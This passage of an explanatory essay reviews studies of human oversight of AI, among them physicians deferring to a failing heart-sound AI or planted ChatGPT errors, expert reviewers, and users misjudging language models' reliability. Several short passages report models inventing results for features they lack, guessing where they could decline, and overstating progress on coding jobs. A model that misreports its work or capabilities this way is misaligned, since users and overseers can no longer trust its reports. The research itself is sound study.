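In the first block, the physicians raised the error rate to about 19%, from the 10% the AI would have had alone. By the formula for the remaining error rate, they must have rejected between nearly 10% of the AI's correct answers, if they never caught its one mistake, and about 21%, if they always caught it.

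The "yes" answers in the third column are less impressive than they look, because an AI that is right half the time on a two-way choice does no better than chance, and nobody can do worse than an AI that is always wrong. The last column matters more for patients in those blocks, since the physicians would have made better diagnoses without the AI.

All of the AI's answers in the last block were wrong, so the physicians' accuracy there is also the share of AI errors they caught. They rejected 58% of the wrong answers, while a physician who ignored the AI and guessed would have rejected half. Anthropic's testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands, but the two tasks are hardly comparable.

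### Why the physicians doubted themselves

As the AI got worse, the physicians lost confidence in their own judgment. In the cognitive forcing group, confidence fell even in the answers they gave before seeing the AI's, although those answers remained just as accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led physicians to doubt themselves rather than the system.

A sensible physician could end up deferring to a faulty AI. Suppose a physician judges 75% of recordings correctly, believes the AI judges 96% correctly, and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. There are only two possible answers, so one of them must be right whenever they disagree. The physician expects to disagree with the AI on 27% of recordings and expects the AI to be right in 89% of those cases, so it is reasonable to defer.

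| AI's true accuracy | Expected disagreements in ten recordings | Share of disagreements in which the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (as advertised) | 2.7 | 89% |
| 90% | 3.0 | 75% |
| 60% | 4.5 | 33% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 25% |
| 0% | 7.5 | 0% |

The only clue that the AI has failed is the growing number of disagreements, and a rise from three in ten to four or five is easy to miss. A physician who notices the rise could attribute it to a decline in either the AI's accuracy or their own. If they still believe the AI is 96% accurate and see five disagreements in ten, they should conclude that their own accuracy has dropped to 50%, no better than guessing.

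In the last block, the AI was always wrong. Because physicians chose between only two answers, the AI agreed with them whenever they were wrong and disagreed whenever they were right. Every switch to the AI's answer therefore replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

The physicians did not have the right answers. If someone had graded the AI's answers in the second block, four mistakes would have been enough to discredit the advertised accuracy of 96%, because a system that accurate makes four or more mistakes in ten cases only about once in 2,300 sets of ten. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than physicians to discover malfunctions because they can monitor many cases at once.

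The evidence that confidence fell faster than trust is weaker. Physicians rated both on five-point scales, and by the last block both had dropped by almost the same amount, confidence from 3.39 to 3.04 and trust from 3.40 to 3.03. "Faster" here means that the fall in initial confidence was statistically clear by the third block and the fall in trust only by the fourth. A decline in trust may have been harder to detect because trust ratings varied much more from person to person and were collected only after every fifth recording. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory. Surprisingly, average trust was still about neutral in a block where the AI got everything wrong.

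### Committing to an answer first

In the last block of Schlicker and colleagues' study, physicians who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had expected committing first, a form of cognitive forcing, to help. It is meant to stop the AI's answer from shaping the physician's own.

The 12.5-point difference doesn't establish that cognitive forcing does harm. Each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely, so a rough 95% interval runs from about 2 points in favour of cognitive forcing to 27 points against it. Still, a large benefit in that block is very unlikely, and there was no overall benefit across the four blocks.

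The calculation in the previous table suggests why. Cognitive forcing ensures that physicians form their own opinion, but not that they know when to prefer it to the AI's. If they believe the AI is right in 89% of disagreements, writing down their answer first only makes it clearer to them that they disagree with a system they think is more accurate. The method may have other benefits that this experiment did not measure, such as keeping diagnostic skills in practice.

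Several features of the experiment limit how far its results apply. The AI's reliability only ever fell, and no group had an AI that stayed reliable throughout, so the effects of a worse AI are mixed up with those of the order. The researchers also cannot say how much of the last block's result comes from the mismatched graphs. The graphs probably did not make the task much harder by themselves, because the cognitive forcing group heard and saw the same mismatched material before the AI's answer appeared and did about as well as in earlier blocks. But that unaided baseline comes from only 24 people.

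The physicians also had no patient to examine, no other test results and no other work to do. Real malfunctions may be subtler than a collapse to zero within 40 recordings, and they would be harder to spot in a busy clinic. But a physician who could examine the patient would have more evidence against a wrong answer.

### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who, unlike those in the heart-sound study, had training in how AI fails. They had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate the output critically.

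Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Three reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the answers for the quality of the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

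Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. These averages differ by 11.6 percentage points, but the reported effect is 14.0 points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The reported effect is larger because it comes from a statistical model that estimates what the gap would be if the groups were alike in other respects. Random assignment makes groups similar on average, but with 22 people in each, one may still have somewhat more skilled physicians or an easier mix of completed cases. If the group with flawed advice had this advantage, the raw averages would understate how much the flawed advice lowered scores.

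Both figures also understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the cases in the flawed group had sound ones. If those cases were unaffected, the loss on the other half was about 23 points by the raw averages and 28 by the adjusted estimate. If the physicians who never consulted ChatGPT also lost nothing, the adjusted loss among those who did was about 40 points.

In ordinary use, far fewer than half of a model's recommendations may be seriously wrong. If 5% were, and each lowered the score for its case by 28 points, the average score would drop by only 1.4 points. That estimate is optimistic because people miss errors more often when errors are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect.

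The scoring adds some uncertainty because two sources describe it differently. AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), which describes the plan before the trial began, lists 2 points for the best choice of leading diagnosis. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* lists 18, with most other items worth a point or less. A physician who accepted a wrong diagnosis would lose many more points under the later scheme. But the direction of the result doesn't depend on the composite score, since accuracy on the leading diagnosis alone was also lower with flawed advice (76.1%) than with unaltered advice (90.5%).

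### Is it really automation bias?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A colleague, a textbook or a referral letter might mislead a physician just as easily. If so, the trial shows that bad advice harms diagnosis, and attributing the harm to automation bias assumes a cause that nobody tested.

The objection is right about the trial's design. Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial compared good advice with partly bad advice from the same source. A notice for a talk by Qazi (2026), *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, describes the 14-point drop as relative to "unassisted physicians", but the trial had no unassisted group.

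This leaves two questions open. One is whether the flawed advice did any harm compared with no advice. Assuming the six cases were equally difficult, physicians who received flawed advice scored roughly 62% on the three cases with planted errors. If unaided physicians had also scored 62% on those cases, the flawed advice would have done no harm to scores, and the gap between the groups would be due entirely to the other group's good advice. If unaided physicians had scored 75%, the flawed advice would have lowered scores by 13 points.

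An earlier trial by Qazi's group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, compared physicians with and without a language model. Those with it scored 71.4%, and those without it scored 42.6%. These scores are probably not on the same scale as those in the later trial, where physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9%. Comparing the two trials therefore can't reliably show that advice with errors in half the cases was better than none, even though the scores suggest it.

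The other question is whether advice misleads more when it comes from a machine. To settle it, researchers would need a control group that receives the same wrong recommendations, word for word, as the opinion of a human colleague. A group without advice would answer the question about harm. The results would then separate as follows:

harm from wrong advice = score without advice − score with wrong advice

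automation bias = score with wrong advice from a "colleague" − score with wrong advice from an "AI"

If wrong advice lowered scores equally under both labels, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right. Goulas and colleagues used similar labels with the Greek teachers, and the AI label made a detectable difference only when the mark was too harsh. So the AI label may have an effect of its own, but that effect may depend on the kind of error.

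Studies that do include a baseline without AI, such as the heart-sound study and one by Jabbour and colleagues, suggest that bad advice does harm. In the Jabbour study, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, and by about nine when its predictions came with an explanation. Neither study included wrong advice from a human.

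*Augmentation or erosion?*, an often-cited study by Dratsch and colleagues, found the same gap. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped, unlike in the heart-sound study, but even very experienced readers misrated more than half the images when the suggestion was wrong.

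The choice of remedy depends on whether the physician would also have believed a colleague, though this makes no difference to a patient who receives the wrong treatment. Teaching people about AI's weaknesses should help if they are too trusting of machines in particular. But if they are too trusting of any confident recommendation, they need a way to tell which ones are wrong.

### A traffic light for doubtful advice

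Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce physicians' over-reliance on AI in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a "nudge", a cue intended to change people's behaviour without restricting their choices.

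The nudge combined a statement of ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes, with a coloured light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration at ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models rated how confident they were in the recommendation. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green at 100%.

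Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on each, or roughly half of the 28-point loss estimated from the earlier trial. But part of the gain could have come from greater reliance on the sound recommendations, since the nudge can also encourage trust in good advice. The published result doesn't separate the two effects.

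The trial also can't show which part of the nudge worked. An accuracy figure alone seems unlikely to be enough. Such a figure may have made matters worse in the heart-sound study, though it was falsely high there. Unlike an average, the light indicates which recommendation is wrong, so it is more like a second opinion from other AI systems than a psychological nudge. It gives the physician better information and so should raise *d′*.

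How well the light would work in a hospital depends on whether the other models detect the error. The planted errors may have been unusually easy to detect, because the researchers altered the recommendations after ChatGPT had produced them. GPT-5.1, one of the three raters, could then flag a mistake that it would not have made itself. When it does make a mistake, it may well be just as confident in the wrong answer when it rates it, and the other two models may lack the same knowledge. A green light on a wrong diagnosis could mislead a physician more than no light. A better test would use errors that the model had made itself.

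### Physicians who saw the outcomes

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians correct a false belief about an AI once they see what happens to their patients. They recruited 105 physicians online, with 13 years' experience on average. The physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as hardly sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

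The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The correct rating of the drug's effectiveness was therefore 50 for both groups, on the study's scale from 0 to 100. The physicians rated it 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others.

The physicians' own decisions helped hide the AI's error. They gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the "hardly sensitive" ones. At the true recovery rates, a typical physician would have seen about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover and about 14 of the 30 "hardly sensitive" ones. The difference arises only because more of the "highly sensitive" patients received a drug that works, but it looks like evidence for the labels. With about three untreated patients in the "highly sensitive" group, the physician could hardly learn how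 many would have recovered without the drug.

A careful physician could have seen through this by comparing only the treated patients, 70% of whom recovered in both groups. That requires counting four kinds of outcome over 60 patients, which few people would do in their heads. In a second experiment, the drug did not work at all, and the physicians did not realise that either.

Vinas and colleagues predicted that physicians who thought the AI more reliable, or who viewed AI more favourably, would follow the labels more closely, but these physicians did not. This is evidence against the simple explanation that a high opinion of AI causes the failure, although the physicians rated the AI's reliability only at the end. In an earlier study of members of the public, the team did not explicitly attribute the labels to an AI and still found much the same pattern. That fits the objection by Zwaan,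 Rodman and Shimizu, because false labels seem to mislead people whether or not they think a machine produced them.

The task gave physicians no medical facts beyond the label, so following the label at first was reasonable. But the result suggests that reviewers who see an AI's errors won't always stop trusting it. These physicians saw every outcome, but no single outcome showed that the AI was wrong, so they needed someone to add the outcomes up for them.

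### Noticing an error without changing an answer

Reviewers can also notice an error without visibly acting on it. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) found this in a different field, with 12 experts who rated teaching videos in a setup similar to cognitive forcing. The experts, all with teaching experience, first scored 12 videos without help on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy. In a later round, they saw an AI's scores and reasons, stated how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. They knew the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had planted errors of at least two points on a five-point scale.

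The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. This corresponds to a *d′* of about 1.1, lower than the 1.8 for people who supervised Yan's simulated assistant. The experts noticed larger errors more often, objecting to 29% of scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. Yet they revised only 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error, slightly more than the 17% they revised after seeing a correct score.

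Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without changing their ratings. In this study the expert's own score was the one that counted, so an expert who had given a sensible score was right to keep it after seeing a wrong one from the AI. Doing so was not a failure of oversight. Only 17% of the revised ratings moved towards the planted error, which is about 11 of the 312 ratings in all.

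In many human-in-the-loop systems, by contrast, the AI's output takes effect unless the reviewer objects. The same reluctance to act would then let errors through even when the reviewer disagreed with the AI.

The experts' reluctance also hurt their accuracy when the AI was right. One video wrongly placed DNA copying in a stage of cell division, when it happens beforehand. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI identified the mistake. Where the researchers had not altered the AI's scores, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw those scores, although part of this improvement could come from rating the same videos twice.

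Committing to an answer first seems to have protected these experts better than the physicians in the heart-sound study. The physicians had read that the AI was 96% accurate, whereas the experts had been explicitly warned to verify its scores. Teaching quality is also partly a matter of opinion, so an expert can disagree with the AI without concluding that either is wrong. But no group of experts saw the AI's scores first, so answering first might not be what protected them.

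### When adding a physician helps

The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The same team had published a smaller meta-analysis, of 106 experiments, in 2024. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, it found that collaboration improved results when people were better at the task than the AI, but not when the AI was better.

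The heart-sound study fits only half of this pattern. In the first block, the AI was more accurate than the physicians working with it, and they lowered its accuracy. In the other three blocks, the physicians were more accurate, so the pattern predicts an improvement, but the AI made them less accurate. People who judge better than an AI can probably improve the result only if they know when to overrule it, and these physicians had every reason to think that the AI was more accurate than they were.

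Trials with unaltered language models mostly resemble the first block. In Qazi's earlier trial, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than physicians who could consult it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three others. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the same group's 2025 trial, access to GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about patient care, but physicians with GPT-4 were not clearly better than GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues (2026) let physicians consult an AI either before or after forming their own opinion. Both arrangements worked better than conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

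According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* argued that AI working without physicians could soon provide better care than physicians working with or without it, at least in some parts of medicine, and that human supervision might make care worse.

That argument depends on the AI continuing to work. In the last block of the heart-sound study, the AI alone would have misjudged every patient, and the physicians, for all their mistakes, got 58% right. We can ask how often such a collapse would have to happen for their supervision to be worthwhile. If *w* is the share of the time that the AI works as it did in the first block, and it is always wrong otherwise, the two arrangements are equally accurate when

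90*w* = 81.45*w* + 58.33(1 − *w*)

which gives a *w* of about 87%. By this measure, the physicians would improve average accuracy only if the AI were completely broken more than about 13% of the time. A hospital that regularly compared a sample of the AI's answers with confirmed diagnoses should discover a total failure long before that. The threshold would be lower if the physicians caught the most dangerous errors, or if they rejected fewer correct answers while the AI was working.

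## Predicting where a language model will fail

The physicians in the heart-sound study at least had an accuracy figure, though it was wrong. People who use a chatbot or a coding assistant usually have to learn from experience what it can do. They check its output most carefully where they expect mistakes, so they won't find many if they expect them in the wrong places.

Misjudging AI can mean several things, so no single rate describes how often people do it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people how likely an AI's answers were to be right. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) studied which tasks people hand over to an AI and what makes them give up on it. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) looked for programmers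 who expected features that their assistant lacked.

| What the researchers counted | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often people had more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one | 122 people, 40 answers each | 59–60% of pairs (guessing would give 50%) |
| People who gave an AI two kinds of maths question when it was better than humans at only one | 59 people, after 60 practice decisions each | 34% |
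| Parents who chose articles over an accurate chatbot after seeing some of its mistakes | 905 parents | 61% after odd mistakes, 51% after more natural ones |
| Programming conversations that assumed a missing feature | about 11,400 conversations | 3.9% |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless because some count answers, some count people and others count conversations. The figures also leave out beliefs about time savings, but *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks too.

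### Judging a model as if it were a person

Most of us assume that a colleague who can solve a differential equation can also add up a bill. Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people reason about ChatGPT the same way. They took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international maths test and measured each question's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. But it did worse than people on the questions they found easy, and its accuracy was unrelated to how difficult people found a question.

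The researchers then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person. When the share of people who got a question wrong was ten percentage points higher, participants rated a person's chance of success about 6.5 points lower and ChatGPT's about 3.2 points lower. They still relied heavily on how hard people found a question when judging ChatGPT, although this was useless for predicting its answers in this case. Seeing ChatGPT fail an easy question also lowered their expectations more than seeing it fail a hard one, and seeing it succeed on a hard question raised them more than seeing it succeed on an easy one.

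This reasoning works well for people. Suppose a student is equally likely to be strong or weak at maths. Strong students get 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while weak students get 80% and 10%. A student who fails an easy question has about a 5% chance of being strong, compared with 31% for one who fails a hard question. But if an AI's mistakes have nothing to do with what people find difficult, failing an easy question is no worse a sign than failing a hard one.

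People seem to assume that an AI will choose as a person would. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, and their predictions were closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people also expect an AI that is good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence that it isn't.

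That expectation can lead people to use AI for everything or for nothing. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, people answered 78% of easy maths questions and 23% of hard ones correctly, while the AI got 66% of both right. Giving the easy questions to people and the hard ones to the AI would get 72% right overall, compared with 66% for the AI alone and about half for people alone. Yet after 60 decisions, each followed by feedback, 34% of participants chose the AI for both kinds. When the researchers removed the AI's name and typing effect and described it as a "black box", only 15% did. The groups were small, and the researchers had picked success rates that made overuse likely, so these percentages are weak evidence of how common overuse is elsewhere.

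A later experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), casts some doubt on how much this habit affects what people do. In it, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. One preregistered prediction was that failures on easy diagrams would put people off more than failures on complex ones.

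More failures lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the failures were on easy or hard diagrams changed the average bid by only about one cent, which could easily be chance, though an effect of a few cents is still possible. The tool's failures followed an obvious pattern, so participants may simply have learned which diagrams it got wrong. Bids also depend on things other than expectations, such as how much someone dislikes risk. Together, the two studies suggest that people use how hard a task is for humans to predict whether an AI will succeed, but that this may matter less once they have seen a clear pattern in its failures.

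### What one answer reveals about the next

Few users see such a clear pattern. They see some of a model's answers and have to guess how it would do on other questions. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), an early study of such guesses, collected 18,972 of them on questions from 79 kinds of test. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate.

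For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A small language model trained on their responses could predict fairly well which pairs would lead them to change it. The model predicted a change more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

The researchers then used this small model as a stand-in for people, to find out how well human expectations would match the answers of eight language models. For each question, the score was

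*b* if the answer was right, and *α*(1 − *b*) if it was wrong

where *b* is the expected chance of a right answer and *α* is the weight given to wrong ones. After averaging, they rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. With *α* at 1, which suits a user who relies on the AI whenever *b* is above 50%, GPT-4 had the best score (0.569). With *α* at 99, for a user who needs to be 99% sure, it had the worst (0.379), although the best was only 0.392.

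These models are long out of date, the last gap is small, and no real user relied on any of the answers. But Vafa and colleagues also argue, without relying on the data, that a better model can give worse results in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user knows this. Another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question, but someone who sees it solve an advanced problem will probably trust it with basic ones too. If that person asks equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong, while the first model's user asks only arithmetic questions and gets no wrong answers.

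Current models still have gaps of this kind, though much smaller ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants that require the same skill. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family, it usually failed on only one of the four questions and got the other three right on all six tries. A user who has seen three correct answers could therefore still wrongly trust the fourth.

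The test also shows that how hard people find a question can be a poor guide to how well a model will answer it. Across 19 kinds of question, models tended to do worse where people did better, with a rank correlation of −0.64. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models struggled to count objects and read text in images, which people found easy. The correlation probably exaggerates the general pattern, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

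### Confident wording

Users may not be able to tell from an answer's wording whether it is right. Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 to exam questions and from GPT-4o to trivia questions, each with the model's explanation. Participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, even though the models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, were higher for the right answer in 75–78% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

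People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. This finding is less certain, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of the chosen exam questions right and PaLM 2 got 50%, so someone who expected the models to perform as well as usual would have looked overconfident.

In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that differed in length and in how sure they sounded. People had less confidence in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am sure". They also had more confidence in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, although the extra text did not help them recognise right answers. They ranked the right answer above the wrong one in 54% of pairs with long explanations, and in 57% when the model gave only its answer and a statement of confidence.

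Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. There, people's confidence in the AI's answers was closer to its actual accuracy, and they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Their own final answers to the exam questions were no more accurate, however, since knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply the right one. Across all the exam questions, when participants replaced the AI's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of those questions.

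Better wording also helps only if the model's confidence is accurate. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 how likely their answers were to be right. On average, the models stated 88% but were right 79% of the time.

This error depends on the difficulty of the task, so subtracting nine points from every stated confidence would not correct it. The models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. One task was to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. When the guess had to fall within a year of the truth, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, every model but one had a stated confidence below its actual accuracy.

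Asking a model in advance whether it can do a job has similar problems. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports that every model tested overestimated how many of 1,140 coding tasks it would solve. The researchers also offered models a series of contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, with tasks chosen so that a model could solve half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the contracts and began to make a profit, but GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. On longer programming jobs, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, so a programmer who asked halfway through how the work was going could have got a misleading answer.

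Most of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined from current models evidently sounded sure, though the share varied widely by developer. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failures, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The researchers didn't count how often the models hedged when they were right, so it isn't clear whether a hedge is a useful sign of error.

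### Features that the assistant lacks

Users sometimes assume a system has features it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues studied programming conversations held between April 2023 and May 2024 on a free chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The chatbot could not open web pages, run code or remember earlier conversations, so a user who pasted a link and asked for a summary of the page was assuming a feature that didn't exist. The researchers used a language model to pick out 754 conversations that might contain such mistakes, then read them all and confirmed 450.

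The resulting 3.9% does not measure the share of programmers with a false belief, because some users may have been testing the chatbot and others may have had false beliefs that never showed in what they typed. The researchers also counted only eight misconceptions that leave clear traces. They left out, for instance, the belief that a chatbot can tell whether a program "works" without running it, because they could not agree on when a user believed it.

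Users often could not discover the mistake from the chatbot's replies. Only a minority of the replies stated plainly that the feature was missing, and some contained made-up results. Among the most common misconceptions, plain refusals were rarest for those where a result was easiest to invent.

Real features can also give false reassurance. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 students use Microsoft's Copilot, which cites web pages. The students trusted the answers more because of the citations, but didn't feel the need to check them. Many also believed that the same question would get the same answer later if the sources had not changed.

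Teaching people how an AI system works may not be enough to help them catch its errors. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical sentences. One group watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other group's video also explained how it worked. The second group understood the system better, yet their letters contained more grammatical errors. The researchers suggest that understanding the system made people trust it too much. The evidence is thin, though. In a pilot with eight people, the explanation had seemed to help, as 11% of the suggestions that people accepted contained errors, compared with 22% without it.

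### Three failures in 100, or fourteen

Even an accurate impression of a model can lead to a wrong prediction if the user applies it to a different kind of task. The five best models on Humanity's First Exam each got 96–98% of answers right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a family four times.

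| What has to be right | Average for the five best models | Failures per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer to one question | 96.9% | 3 |
| Four answers to the same question | 95.5% | 4 or 5 |
| Four answers to each of four similar questions | 85.8% | 14 |

Suppose a user tries one of these models on single questions, finds that 97% of the answers are right, and builds a service that needs 16 right answers for each customer. If the tasks resemble this test, the service will disappoint about 14 customers in 100, not the 3 that the user might expect from the accuracy on single questions.

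If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, the service would fail even more often, for about 39 customers in 100. It fails less often than that because a model that gets a question wrong once tends to get it wrong again, so asking the same question four times adds few failures. Most of the increase in failures comes from the small changes between questions, so testing a model by repeating one question would miss most of the problem.

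Small differences between models grow in the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single answers (91.2% against 97.8%) but by 29.4 points on whole families (63.0% against 92.4%).

These results don't show that the models are less reliable than people. On the original questions in each family, people working alone scored 90.8%, lower than the best models. Nobody asked these people to answer four versions of a question four times each, so their consistency is unknown.

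Users also can't easily see whether a model will guess when it can't answer a question correctly. In October and November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported how often models guessed on such questions instead of declining to answer. The rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

These rates affect how likely an answer is to be right. Suppose that two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. One that guesses on 4% of the other 40 gives about 2 wrong answers, so 97% of its answers are right. One that guesses on 59% gives about 24 wrong answers, so only 72% are right. A user who switched from the first model to the second and trusted its answers as much as before would accept far too many wrong ones.

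GPT-6.2 Astra guessed most often and was also the most consistent model on Humanity's First Exam, while Gemini 4 Argon, which hardly ever guessed, came seventh. We therefore can't infer from these models' consistency on simple tasks that they will admit when they don't know something, though we might infer this about a person.

### When people expect too little

People can also give up on a good system because its mistakes look strange. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and parenting. They showed current and expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. Other parents judged all the answers equally useless, but some mistakes were more natural than others. For example, if someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is an easier mistake to understand than a recommendation for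 baby food.

Parents who saw mistakes that looked less human lost more trust in Dewey, and 39% chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 49% of parents who saw more natural mistakes. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use Dewey, about 6 and 15 people, so the effect on use is much less certain. Both groups saw only failures, so they had little way of knowing that parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers highly useful. But the difference between the groups suggests that people infer too much from how human a mistake looks.

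The bids in Anthis and colleagues' experiment also suggest that people can undervalue a tool that works well. If participants who saw one failure in ten had expected the tool to succeed 90% of the time, the chance to win 50 cents would have been worth 45 cents to them, but they bid 27 cents. Those who saw five failures bid 21 cents for a chance worth 25 cents. Some caution made sense, because participants saw only ten examples and had to write their own instructions for the tool. But doubts about their instructions should have reduced all bids by the same proportion. The worse tool's success rate was 44% lower than the better tool's, yet bids for it were only 22% lower. Participants evidently undervalued the better tool more than the worse one.

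In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who thought they were better than an AI at spotting lies tended to depart further from its scores, with a correlation of 0.34. The correlation doesn't show that their low opinion of the AI caused this, and ignoring a lie detector that really was worse than they were would be sensible.

People may also expect too little of AI because of what they hear about it. Kelly and colleagues chose the topics of their test partly from widely shared social media posts in which new models failed at elementary tasks. Such posts spread because the failures are surprising, while correct answers to simple questions, such as counting mugs, are rarely shared. Someone who learned about AI mainly from these posts would probably not guess that the best models get about 97% of such questions right.

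Institutions can write low expectations of AI into their rules. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) criticises the slogan that language models are "just autocomplete". The models are first trained to predict the next word, but companies then train them further and connect them to search engines and other tools. Lin found similar simplifications in the policies of academic publishers. As of April 2026, SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science stated that these systems "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". That broad claim is hard to reconcile with the formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, that Kelly and colleagues mention. Lin also criticises exaggerated views of AI, but the article is an argument rather than a survey, so it doesn't show how many people hold either kind of view.

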